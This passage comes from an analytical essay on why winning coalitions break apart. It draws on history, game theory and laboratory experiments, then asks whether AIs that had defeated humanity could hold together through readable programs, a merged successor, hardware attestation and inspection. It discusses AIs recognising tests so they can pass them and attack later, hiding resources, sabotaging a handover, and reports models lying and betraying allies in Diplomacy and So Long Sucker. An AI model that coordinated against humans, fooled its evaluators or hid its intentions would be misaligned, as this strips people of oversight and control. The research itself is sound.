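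Wolford had already written about peace after a joint victory, in *The Problem of Shared Victory* (2017). The later study is about why some winning coalitions last and others do not. In its model, the winners' relative strength is changing, and the defeated side may try to overturn the settlement. The winners can deter the defeated side together, but they lose that protection if they fight each other.

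In the earlier example, B attacked because fighting was worth 0.4 to it and peace at most 0.3. If every fight between A and B carried a 10 per cent chance that their old enemy would return and take the whole prize, fighting today would be worth only 0.35 to B. Fighting tomorrow would be worth 0.62 to A, so A would accept a deal that left B with up to 0.38. That is more than 0.35, so B would no longer have to attack. With these numbers, any chance above about 8 per cent makes such a deal possible. If power shifted more, the chance would have to be higher.

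Phillips and Wolford found the same pattern in the historical data. When power shifted within a winning coalition, the partners were more likely to go to war with each other, but only if the defeated side was not too powerful. An enemy strong enough to keep the victors together can also threaten them, so they still have to deter it. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos 2026) presents a newer model, which suggests that deterrence can be difficult even for loyal partners. If war becomes more attractive to the coalition's leading power, the coalition deters attacks better, but the other members leave more of the work of deterrence to the leader.

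### Riker's size principle

William Riker's explanation for why winning coalitions collapse begins with how they form. According to his size principle, when one side can gain only what another loses and the players know what they need to win, they will form a coalition just large enough to win. Suppose five equal parties divide a prize by majority vote. Three of them can take a third each. Adding a fourth would cut each share to a quarter without making victory more certain.

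In a passage Davis quotes, Riker expected the victors in a total war to keep the "zero-sum habits of thought" they acquired in the war and to "begin to squabble among themselves". He based this on the coalitions that defeated Napoleon, Germany in 1918, and Germany and Japan in 1945.

The principle gives a good reason why a victor might want fewer partners, but it does not explain why the victors would fight when, by Fearon's reasoning, both sides could do better by agreeing on a division. Riker's argument therefore explains the fighting only if there is a commitment problem or the victors still think as if only relative gains mattered.

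### Do alliances usually outlive victory?

Davis studied almost the same cases as Riker and concluded that falling out after victory is rare. By his strict definition, former allies had fallen out only if they began to form alliances or arm against each other, or if they could not divide the spoils because each feared the other's gains. Of the five coalitions he examined, only the one against Hitler clearly met this standard, and only in part.

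A count of later wars between members gives a very different result for the same five:

| Victorious coalition | Relations after victory | Later war between members |
|---|---|---|
| Against Napoleon, 1815 | The alliance survived in some form for decades | Britain and Russia, 1854 |
| Against Russia, 1856 | Britain, France and Austria jointly guaranteed the peace | France and Austria, 1859, although Austria had not fought Russia |
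| Against Denmark, 1864 | Prussia and Austria divided the conquered duchies | Prussia and Austria, 1866 |
| Against Germany, 1918 | Britain and France disagreed over reparations but kept cooperating | Italy and Britain, 1940; Japan and the United States, 1941 |
| Against Germany and Japan, 1945 | The United States and the Soviet Union became rivals | The United States and China, 1950 |

The two approaches treat the war of 1866 very differently. Prussia and Austria fought within two years of their joint victory, so a count of wars would include them. Davis thinks their quarrel over the duchies they had taken from Denmark was only a proxy for a larger dispute over who would unite Germany, and on what terms. They had already divided the duchies, with Prussia getting Schleswig and Austria getting Holstein. If he is right, the two might have fought even without a shared victory.

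Davis's evidence on Britain and France after 1918 is stronger. France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in 1923 to force Germany to pay reparations. Britain disapproved but did not join Germany against France. The dispute led to a new payment plan in 1924 and to the Locarno agreements on western Europe's borders in 1925. He gave much less attention to Italy and Japan, which were also victors.

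Davis anticipated the reply that these alliances did collapse, only later, and called it an excuse unless somebody could explain the delay. Shifting power is a reasonable explanation, since partners can keep an agreement for years while it suits them both and break it once their relative strength changes. But a historian would still have to show, for each war, that the change in strength mattered and that the original settlement was at stake.

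### What the counts cannot show

The figure of twelve in twenty-six counts wars that came within weeks together with wars that came decades later. It also counts a coalition as broken if any two members fought, which makes large coalitions look fragile. If every pair of partners had a 5 per cent chance of a later war, independently of the others, a coalition of four would have about a 26 per cent chance of breaking down, and a coalition of ten, which has forty-five pairs, about a 90 per cent chance.

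The basic count also lacks a comparison group. Allies are often neighbours with interests in the same region, and such states have more occasions for war whether or not they have won one together. To learn whether victory makes war more likely, researchers would have to compare former partners with similar states that had never been partners. Even that comparison could mislead, because governments choose their allies. States that expect betrayal may refuse to join a coalition, and those that join may already have been unusually friendly or desperate.

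Twenty-six coalitions is also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from a much larger group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 65 per cent. Dividing them further, by shifts in power and by the strength of the defeated side, leaves few coalitions of each kind. And the count covers wars between states, so we can infer little from it about commanders such as Octavian or Almagro.

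### An experiment with winning allies

Laboratory experiments avoid one of these problems, because the researchers decide who is allied with whom. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, ran one with 282 participants at the University of Munich. The discussion paper gives the figures below, and the journal article of 2015 has the same main conclusions. Each person played twenty-four rounds, with partners changing at random, and each round went as follows:

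1. Two allies competed with a lone opponent for 450 tokens, worth €10. Each of the three chose how many tokens to spend, up to 250, and nobody got them back. The allies' chance of winning was equal to their share of all the tokens spent.
2. If the allies won, each chose whether to share the prize or fight for it. They shared it if both wanted to. If only one wanted to fight, there was a 90 per cent chance that they had to.
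3. In a fight, the two allies again chose how many tokens to spend. Each one's chance of taking all 450 was equal to his or her share of what the two spent.

A player who cares only about money should always share. An equal split gave each ally 225 tokens. Fighting would also win each ally 225 tokens on average, but in theory each would spend 112.5 on the fight, leaving 112.5. The players who actually fought spent about 165 tokens each, which left them with an average of 60.

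Ke and colleagues compared four versions of the game:

| Version | Players who chose to fight | Winning alliances that fought |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70–30 split | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal split, after a private statement of intentions | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal split, after a public statement of intentions | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Most players wanted to share, but one unwilling partner was usually enough to start a fight, so nearly a quarter of the winning alliances fought in the first version even though only about one player in seven chose to fight.

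In the 70–30 version, a random draw after the victory decided who would get the larger share. The smaller share was 135 tokens, which was more than a fight was worth. Even so, players offered 30 per cent were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a fight than players offered half, while those offered 70 per cent were about 11 points less likely. The two allies would have been equally strong in a fight, so the unequal division did not match their power. Real victors face a similar problem when a treaty gives one of them much less than it thinks it could take.

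The expected quarrel also weakened the alliance. Each ally spent an average of about 54 tokens against the opponent in the equal version, and about 17 fewer in the 70–30 version.

### Promises without penalties

In the public version, the allies told each other before the first contest whether they meant to share or fight, though they didn't have to keep their word. About 89 per cent said they would share, compared with 81 per cent when only the researchers could see the answer. But winning alliances fought about as often as they did without any announcements.

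Some players seem to have promised to share because announcing a fight would have lost them help. When a player announced a fight, the partner spent about 31 fewer tokens against the opponent. In the public version, 69 per cent of the players who did not do as they had announced had promised to share and then chose to fight. In the private version, where there was nobody to mislead, most of the changes were from fighting to sharing.

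These were very weak promises. A player who broke one faced no penalty and got a new partner in the next round, so players had little reputation to lose. The result supports Hobbes's doubts about promises that no one enforces, but it does not show that a promise would fail if breaking it carried a heavy penalty, or if the partner could check in advance whether it would be kept.

### Who did more of the fighting

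Serbia asked for more land than the treaty allowed partly because it had done more than the treaty required. Players in Munich behaved similarly. The more a player had outspent their partner in fighting the opponent, the more likely that player was to reject the equal split. A difference of 100 tokens went with a rejection rate roughly 10 percentage points higher. When the two had contributed very unequally, they also spent more on fighting each other.

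Players may have felt they had earned a larger share, wanted to punish a partner who had let them do the work, or tried to win back tokens they had already spent. The experiment cannot separate these motives. Players also chose their own contributions, so people who spend heavily against an enemy may simply be more willing to fight anyone.

None of this was a commitment problem, because the computer paid out any split that both players accepted, neither could gain by striking first, and their strength did not change while they waited. Ke and colleagues suggest that some players cared more about beating their partner than about how much they earned. Others may have enjoyed the contest. For such people, a guarantee that the partner will keep the agreement is not enough, because they do not want the agreement.

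The stakes were tiny, and the players were anonymous. A general who loses a civil war may lose his life, which should make him more careful than a student who loses a few euros. But he may also feel more strongly about an unequal share.

### Former allies and strangers

In *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), the same researchers had already tested whether fighting side by side makes people gentler with each other afterwards. The players could not choose between sharing and fighting. Some winning allies always shared the 450 tokens equally, and others always had to fight for them. A separate group of strangers, who had not been allies, fought for the same prize.

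The theory predicts that an alliance will be much weaker if its members are certain to fight each other after winning. That fight halves what each ally can expect from defeating the opponent, from 225 tokens to 112.5, so the allies should cut their joint spending from 50 tokens to 18. The opponent should cut back too, from 100 to 72, but the allies' chance of winning would still fall from one in three to one in five.

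In the published article, Ke and colleagues report that allies who expected to fight each other put less into the joint effort, and that former allies fought each other "even more vigorously" than strangers did.

The 2010 working paper had different results. With 240 participants, Ke and colleagues found no significant drop in joint effort and no significant difference between former allies and strangers. The comparison with strangers relied on a single session of 24 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The allies together also spent about as much as their opponent, but in the published results they spent half as much, according to a 2012 Max Planck Society press release.

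The published article should carry more weight, but the change from the working paper is a reason for caution about how much harder former allies fight. An independent replication would help. In both versions, a shared victory did not reduce the fighting overall. In the working paper, 37.5 per cent of former allies said they had tried to keep their spending low so that both would earn more, compared with 16.7 per cent of strangers. This was a small sign of loyalty, but the two groups actually spent about the same.

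The press release advised allies to agree on how to divide the prize before they fight for it. The later experiment suggests this is not enough. Its players knew from the start that an equal split was available, and nearly a quarter of the winning alliances still fought among themselves.

Theorists also disagree about whether distrust weakens an alliance. In Niou and Zeigler's model in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, allies who may later fight each other commit more resources to the war and leave less of the work to their partners, which makes their coalition more likely to win. The weaker allies commit a larger proportion of what they have than the stronger ones. The Munich game instead gives players a reason to commit less, because tokens spent against the opponent are gone and give no advantage in the second fight.

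### Testing whether weak players avoid strong partners

The models of three rivals discussed with the Roman case predict that a weak player may refuse a strong partner who could turn on it later. *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea with votes instead of fights. One strong player and three weak ones had to form a majority coalition to win a prize. In one version, the players made a binding agreement that settled both the coalition and how to divide the prize. In another, they formed the coalition first and divided the prize afterwards, and the division needed more than two-thirds of the votes inside the coalition.

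Suppose each weak player has 10 votes. A strong player with 18 votes can form a majority with one weak partner but has only 64 per cent of their combined votes, so it needs the partner's consent to divide the prize. With 22 votes, it has 69 per cent and can take the whole prize. The weak player should anticipate this and look for other partners.

That is broadly what happened. When agreements were binding, extra votes did not significantly change the strong player's chance of being in the winning coalition. When the division came later, a player who had become too strong was in the winning coalition less often and earned less on average. Letting the players discuss the division beforehand did not solve the problem. The strong player would have gained from being able to bind itself, as A would have in the worked example.

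Jandoc and Juarez (2019) came closer to testing the model by Acemoglu and colleagues directly. Their players had different amounts of power and formed coalitions to win a prize, knowing that the winners might later split again. A short-sighted player would choose the coalition that offered the best immediate share, while a far-sighted one would consider whether that coalition would survive. With experience, the players became more far-sighted and behaved more as the model predicts, but generals and governments seldom face the same problem so many times.

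The weaker side could not win by luck in either experiment, but in Polborn and Polborn's model, luck is what allows coalitions to form even when their members expect to fight each other later. A player's power can also grow with its share of the prize. Jandoc (2016) studied this in his dissertation, *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*. He found that in some cases no rule for choosing coalitions can guarantee that the winners will stay together, unless there are limits on how power is distributed or on which coalitions can form.

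## Whether verifiable commitments would hold AIs together after a human defeat

The players in Munich could tell their partners that they meant to share, but the partners had no way to check. AIs might give each other better evidence. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as devices for making commitments. A contract usually needs a court to enforce it, and a reputation matters little to a victor with nobody left to deal with. The proposals for victorious AIs therefore rely mainly on delegation and hardware. An AI could hand its decisions to a program that its partners have read, or to a new AI that they have helped to build. It could also run on chips that stop it from breaking its commitments.

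### Programs that read each other

Suppose that two AIs, A and B, have defeated humanity, and that each must choose between keeping the peace and launching a surprise attack. The table shows what each result is worth, with A's value first:

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the peace | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A attacks | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A gets one point more by attacking, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both attack and get 0, although they would have got 2 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

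*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how players who act through computer programs can keep the peace. Each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other before it chooses. Suppose both players submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program's text is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. The texts match, so both programs keep the peace and each player gets 2. If B submits any other program, A's program attacks and B gets at most 0. The same is true for A, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its program alone.

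Tennenholtz extended the idea to other games and to any number of players. The programs carry out an agreed plan, and if one player submits a different program, the others' programs punish that player as hard as they can. This can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it would get under the punishment. But the threat deters only a player who deviates alone. Two of three victors could still change their programs together and turn on the third, much as Antony and Octavian took provinces from Lepidus after Philippi.

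Peace that depends on matching program text is also fragile. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that two programs with the same policy would defect against each other if their code were written differently. The paper studied a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it does not. As long as the rules of proof are sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

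It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each needs a proof about the other. They do cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove that a certain statement would be true if the statement had a proof. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second finds it and cooperates.
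2. If there is a proof that the second cooperates, the first finds it and cooperates.
3. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do. The system can establish this from the text of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs.

This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. A variant called PrudentBot defects against such a program, because PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. An AI that followed PrudentBot's rule would keep the peace with a similar partner but attack one that had promised peace unconditionally.

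Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved results of this kind for programs that can only search for proofs up to a certain length, and checked them by computer. They also used the values in the table above to simulate populations of eight programs in which the higher-scoring ones became more common. When the programs could read each other completely, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. Victorious AIs might not have time to learn this way, since one successful attack could decide the outcome permanently.

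Reading code has worked less well in practice. Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs would do, because running the proof searches would be impractical. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's code. According to the paper, analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

### Merging into one successor

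Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list, compared AIs that want to cooperate with companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. A merger avoids some of this, but the merged company then has to keep its managers and staff working for the owners. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without this second problem:

1. They agree on how much weight to give each AI's goals.
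2. They build a new AI that pursues the weighted average, and each checks the construction.
3. They transfer all their information and physical assets to it.

The partners only have to verify the new AI while they are building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. The partners also don't need lasting promises, because the original AIs keep nothing to fight with.

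Dai also considered AIs that stay separate but alter themselves to pursue a combined goal. They might need a trusted third party to check the changes. Dai noted that this process could stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain. The last two groups would then be in much the same position as Antony and Octavian after the fall of Lepidus.

A less drastic option is a joint enforcer. The partners would keep their own goals and most of their resources, but would build an AI strong enough to defeat any of them and have it punish whoever broke the agreement. It would be like Hobbes's ruler, except that its subjects could inspect it before giving it power. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, combines the two ideas in a successor that pursues a weighted sum of the AIs' goals and also keeps the peace. The AIs could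 not build this successor while humans were still in the way, but they could expect to build it afterwards. A commenter on the essay objected that Germany and Japan would almost certainly have come into conflict if they had won the Second World War. The objection is plausible, but Germany and Japan had no way to build a successor that both could inspect.

A fixed weighted average of the parties' interests is not always the best deal. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties who build a machine together but hold different beliefs about the world. Critch proved that if no other plan would be better for both parties, the machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs and give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

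Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an asteroid is rich in metal, while B puts the chance at 20 per cent. They start with equal weights. If the asteroid is rich, their weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, so A has 80 per cent of the total. If it is poor, B has 80 per cent. Each expects to end up with 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, although they cannot both be right. If a larger weight brings a matching share of resources, both prefer this arrangement to a fixed half.

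In effect, the two have made a bet. A human victor who lost such a bet might go to war over it, but after a merger the loser no longer has an army. But Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and agree on the machine's plan. A summary by MIRI, the research institute where Critch worked, leaves the parties' alternatives to a deal for future work. For victorious AIs, the main alternative would be war.

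If AIs could merge easily, they would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* uses this point against the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that humans might keep their property under the same laws that AIs used with each other.

### Which causes of collapse would remain

The proposals would deal with some of the causes that broke up human coalitions much better than others:

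| Cause of collapse | Programs that read each other | Joint enforcer | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous terms | Remains | Remains, but the enforcer can settle disputes | Partly removed, since there is no border to interpret |
| Shifting power | Removed if the program still binds the stronger side later | Removed while the enforcer is stronger than the partners | Removed |
| Changed circumstances | Remains unless the terms cover them | Remains unless the enforcer may adjust the terms | Mostly removed |
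| Handing over first | Removed for simultaneous choices, but not for transfers | Returns while the partners arm the enforcer | Returns during the handover |
| No outside enforcer | Matters less, because the programs carry out the terms | Removed | No longer matters |
| An enemy that cannot return | Remains | Remains | Remains, but no separate partners are left |

Verifiable commitments would help most with the problem of shifting power. In the original worked example, B attacked because it could expect at most 0.3 tomorrow. If B could read the program that will control A's forces tomorrow, and that program gave B half, peace would be worth 0.5 to B and an attack only 0.4. The program would have to control whatever A acquired later as well as what it had today. Antigonus, for example, became dangerous with an army he received only after the victory over Perdiccas.

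If two AIs write a commitment as code and run it on the same information, they get the same answer, so they cannot disagree about what the code requires. But no program could have determined whether Pizarro or Almagro owned Cuzco until somebody had measured the latitude. The promise of free elections in Poland would have been even harder to write as code. A program with a gap in its terms may also produce a definite result that neither side intended.

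Changed circumstances could make a binding promise worse than an ordinary one. If Serbia had been unable to break its treaty with Bulgaria, it would have had to give up Veles and Bitola even though it had not gained a port. Serbian leaders who foresaw this might have bargained much harder or refused to sign. A merged successor could cope better with surprises because it would judge any new situation by the same weighted goals, so its makers would not need to write a separate clause for each possibility.

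Antony and Almagro both suffered from handing over first. Programs that choose at the same moment avoid this problem, but moving factories and weapons to a successor takes time. The partners could design the successor so that nobody loses by transferring first. If A transfers its resources before B, the successor acts exactly as A would have until B's transfer is complete, and only then adopts the joint goals. This assumes that the partners have built the successor correctly.

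None of the proposals brings back a common enemy, since a human defeat is permanent by definition. The lack of one would hardly matter if the commitments held, but if they failed, the AIs would have one less reason to avoid a war with each other.

### How reliable detection would have to be

Unless the AIs merge completely, each of them may later get a chance to cheat. Suppose an AI has a share *s* of everything. If it breaks the agreement undetected, it wins everything. If its partners detect the breach, it loses everything. Let *q* be the probability of detection. Cheating is then worth 1 − *q* on average, and keeping the agreement is worth *s*. The AI keeps faith only if

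*q* ≥ 1 − *s*.

| Share of the spoils | Lowest detection probability that keeps the AI honest |
|---|---|
| One half | 50% |
| One third | 67% |
| One quarter | 75% |
| One tenth | 90% |
| One hundredth | 99% |

Partners with small shares are the hardest to keep in a coalition, because they have the least to lose. Adding members therefore raises the detection rate that inspections must achieve, from 50 per cent with two equal partners to 90 per cent with ten.

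The calculation assumes that:

- twice as large a share is worth twice as much to the AI;
- an undetected breach always succeeds;
- detection always comes early enough to stop the breach, and the partners then take everything from the cheat;
- the AI knows the chance of detection and expects its partners to keep the agreement.

The detection rate needed to deter cheating can change a lot under different assumptions. If an undetected attack succeeds only half the time, a rate of 80 per cent is enough to deter a partner with a tenth of the total, and a partner with half has no reason to cheat even if it would never be detected. But if a partner with half could keep a fifth of the total even after being caught, the required rate would rise from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

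The detection rate needed to deter an AI also depends on its goals. Suppose it values a share of the resources at the square root of that share, so each further gain is worth less to it than the last. A tenth is then worth about 0.32, and a detection rate of 68 per cent is enough. An AI that could achieve its goal only with nearly all the resources would be much harder to deter.

An AI that intends to cheat can also wait until inspection is weakest, so inspection has to be good enough even then. If each year brings a 1 per cent chance of an opportunity to cheat undetected, the chance of at least one within a century is about 63 per cent. This is a strong argument for Dai's merger, which needs reliable checks only during construction and the handover.

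### Reading neural networks

The obvious objection is that today's AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on enormous numbers of learned values that nobody can read like ordinary instructions. Duclaux and colleagues accept that much work remains before their theory applies to such systems. They expect help from mechanistic interpretability, the study of which calculations inside a network produce its behaviour. If this research succeeds, one AI might be able to find the parts of another that determine whether it will keep an agreement.

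AIs could also submit readable programs to act for them instead of exposing their networks. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models read 239 such programs, each a strategy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled all the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better. But these programs came from a public research library, and a program written to deceive its readers would be a harder test.

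AIs could also restrict one another's actions without understanding how the others think. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gate called the Airlock, which carries out an AI's action only if the AI supplies a proof that the action follows the agreed rules. The AI does the hard work of finding the proof, and a small program checks it. In one example, an AI booking a trip may spend at most 2,000 and use only hotels with a rating of at least 7. Victorious AIs could put similar gates in front of their weapons and factories. They would still have to define "preparing an attack" as precisely as a spending limit, and make sure that no machinery bypassed the gate.

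Partial understanding might be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues repeated their simulations with programs that received only probabilities about which of the eight programs they were facing. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program learned nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it knew exactly which program it faced. The researchers also varied how sure a program had to be that its opponent was one it was willing to cooperate with before it did so. In one set of simulations, programs that had to be 80 per cent sure always defected in equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that had to be certain needed complete transparency to cooperate.

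The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, so they are not forecasts for real AIs. The pattern is still informative because an AI that could lose everything by trusting the wrong partner would probably want to be very sure of a partner before trusting it.

### Tests that an AI can recognise

If AIs cannot read each other's networks, they could test each other's behaviour. But Duclaux and colleagues proved that neither reading nor testing programs changes the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides then attack.

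An AI that can tell tests apart from real situations can pass every test and still attack when it has a real opportunity. Duclaux and colleagues connect this with a current concern about evaluation awareness, meaning that an AI system recognises when it is being tested.

Victorious AIs would find it especially hard to test what a partner would do with a chance to take everything. They would have to give it a real chance or convince it that it had one. They might run a copy of the partner in a simulated world, but the simulation would have to fool a very capable AI, and they would need to know that the copy was accurate.

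### Copies, hidden resources and sabotage

An AI could show its partners one program and let another control its forces. Hardware attestation might prevent this. As *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains, a chip can use a key that nobody can extract to sign a report of the software it is running. A partner can then check the software and the machine. But the report covers only that machine, and the partner has to trust whoever made the chip. After a human defeat, the maker might be a rival AI. The AIs could supervise the chip factory together, but they would also need to trust their inspection equipment.

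An AI might also pass an inspection and alter itself the next day. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that hold their users to a set of rules for a fixed period. The user could not cancel the rules, and the chips could prove to others that the commitment was in force. Users could promise to renew the commitment well before it expired, so that a missed renewal would warn the others. The warning would help only if the others were still strong enough to respond. If one partner had grown much stronger in the meantime, a missed renewal might provoke the kind of attack that B made in the worked example.

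Reading an AI's code would not reveal a secret factory or a backup copy, much as inspectors under the Baruch Plan might have missed a secret atomic plant. After a merger, a hidden reserve might be too small to matter. By Polborn and Polborn's formula with α = 2, an AI that had hidden a tenth of all resources would have about a 1 per cent chance of beating the merged successor, which would hold the rest. But with α = 1, its chance would be 10 per cent.

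Even a small chance of success might tempt an AI with hidden reserves to attack, because it could lose very little if it failed. The successor would still pursue that AI's goals with the agreed weight. To deter one another from hiding reserves, the partners would have to instruct the successor to drop the goals of any AI that had done so. Each partner would then have to accept the risk that the successor would wrongly accuse it.

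The handover gives every partner a chance to sabotage it. *A Common-Sense Case* acknowledges that an AI might try to make the joint successor favour its own goals. It answers that humans sometimes manage comparable projects, such as international treaties, and that far more capable AIs should manage too. This is not very reassuring, because the six human coalitions broke many treaties. The essay's better answer is that cryptography might let the partners approve the successor only if it has the goals they agreed on.

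That answer depends on whether the AIs can state their goals precisely enough for others to check. The essay assumes that they will learn to do this even if they began as unreadable networks. But an AI's goals may be hard to separate from the rest of its network, or may change with the situation. Its partners could still divide territory with it, but they would not know what to enter for its goals in a weighted average.

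### Bargaining over the weights

Even if all these checks work perfectly, the partners still have to agree on their shares. In the worked example, any split that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than a fight. If A insists on 0.58 and B on 0.55, they have no deal. A binding agreement could make each side more stubborn, because the result would be permanent. Partners who expect to renegotiate have less reason to hold out for a slightly larger share.

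Inspection could help with one part of this problem, the hidden information that Fearon described. AIs that could examine each other's forces would be less likely to disagree about who would win. But a secret weapon may lose its value once the other side has seen it. The other side could instead verifiably promise the weapon's owner a larger share if a check confirmed the owner's claims about it. A program the two sides built together could run the check, report only whether the weapon worked, and then delete the data it had collected.

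Equal weights can still leave one partner with nothing. Suppose A and B want to make as much as possible of two different products, and a tonne of metal yields 10 units of A's product or 11 of B's. A successor that gave equal weight to every unit would turn all the metal into B's product. A small improvement in A's production method could reverse the result. The partners could avoid this by giving each goal a fixed share of the metal. They could also have the successor choose once, at random, which product to make, which Critch's model allows.

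AIs with certain goals would gain little from a merger. If A wants to preserve a forest and B wants to clear it, the successor cannot fully satisfy both. They could still divide the forest and save what a war would have destroyed. But if A cares only about having more than B, no weighting of their goals in the successor would please both. Such an AI might prefer a fight to any division, as some of the players in Munich may have.

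## How today's language models treat allies in games with one winner

The proposals for verifiable commitments are mostly theory, but researchers have watched existing language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, form alliances and break them. The models played games in which a player needs allies to get ahead but only one player can win. In other experiments, models could read each other's programs or make promises they could not break.

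### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe in 1901, and the first to hold 18 wins. Players negotiate before each move, then write their orders in secret. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, but the rules allow players to break their promises.

In June 2025, the technology publication Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, which set eighteen models against each other, seven at a time. Each could send up to five messages before a move. Alex Duffy, the programmer who built it, reported that the most successful models learned to lie to and betray other players. According to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy*, an OpenAI model won. The news site Xataka On reported that OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray others even when this guaranteed its defeat.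 These reports do not show how often models broke their promises.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, measured this. The model they were testing always played France, against six opponents run by a small model. Over 20 games each, o3 had the highest average score, though its lead over Kimi-K2 was too small to mean much. For four models, they also used GPT-4o to identify France's promises in eight games and judge whether its next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the type of promise:

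| Model | Defence or non-aggression | Staying out of a conflict | Joint attack | Supporting another's unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

The models mostly kept promises to leave others alone and broke promises to help them. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. The models often wrote support orders that the game rejected as invalid, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

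Human players also break alliances often. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a study of online Diplomacy, found that a friendship two seasons old had a 35 per cent chance of ending, compared with 23 per cent for one that had lasted ten seasons or more. These figures measure whether friendships end, not whether players keep individual promises, so they do not show whether people or models are more reliable.

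As most models gained supply centres, they came to regard the other players more as enemies. When the players could not talk, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but when they could, it did so by only 0.65. Alliances may have held o3 back, since Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations made it reluctant to take territory from its allies.

### So Long Sucker

Four game theorists, including John Nash, designed So Long Sucker in 1950 so that nobody can win without betraying an ally. Four players take turns adding coloured chips to piles, and a player captures a pile by adding a chip of the same colour as the one below it. Anyone who runs out of chips must get help from another player or leave the game, and the last player left wins.

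*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) describes 146 games among four models in January 2026. GPT-OSS 120B won 67 per cent of the shortest games and Gemini 3 Flash won 9 per cent. In the longest games, Gemini won 70 per cent and GPT-OSS 20 per cent. An earlier version gives 90 and 10 per cent for the longest games, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Gemini sometimes offered to keep an ally's chips safe in an "alliance bank" and return them later. In one game it announced that the bank was closed, then won. Its victims had made the same mistake as Almagro, who freed his hostage before he had secured Cuzco. Models could also reason in private, and in 107 cases what a model wrote there contradicted what it told the other players.

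In sixteen more games, four copies of Gemini played each other. They never mentioned an alliance bank, and instead talked about taking turns fairly. Each won about a quarter of the games. The article concludes that Gemini cooperates when it expects cooperation in return and exploits weaker players. Another possible explanation is that four copies of one model tend to suggest the same plan and accept it.

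Members of the public then played 605 games, each against three AIs, and won 88 per cent of them. When an AI captured a pile, it targeted another AI 86 per cent of the time. This may not show a failure to unite against the human, because each AI started with two AI opponents and one human opponent, so random choices would have produced about 67 per cent at first. The AIs also had little reason to unite, since only one of them could win.

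### A betrayal in Agent Island

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) tested newer models in a contest inspired by the television show *Survivor*. *Elimination Game Benchmark* (lechmazur) describes an older contest with similar rules, which used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. In *Agent Island*, seven players start each game. In each of five rounds, they hold private conversations, make public speeches and vote secretly to remove one player. The five removed players then choose the winner from the last two, so players have a reason not to anger those they vote out.

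Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 per cent, about three times what chance would give it. Murphy did not count how many alliances formed or how many ended in betrayal, but published the logs, including one game that shows an alliance turning on its own member. The players had random four-letter names, shortened here to their initials:

| Round | X voted against | P voted against | Who left |
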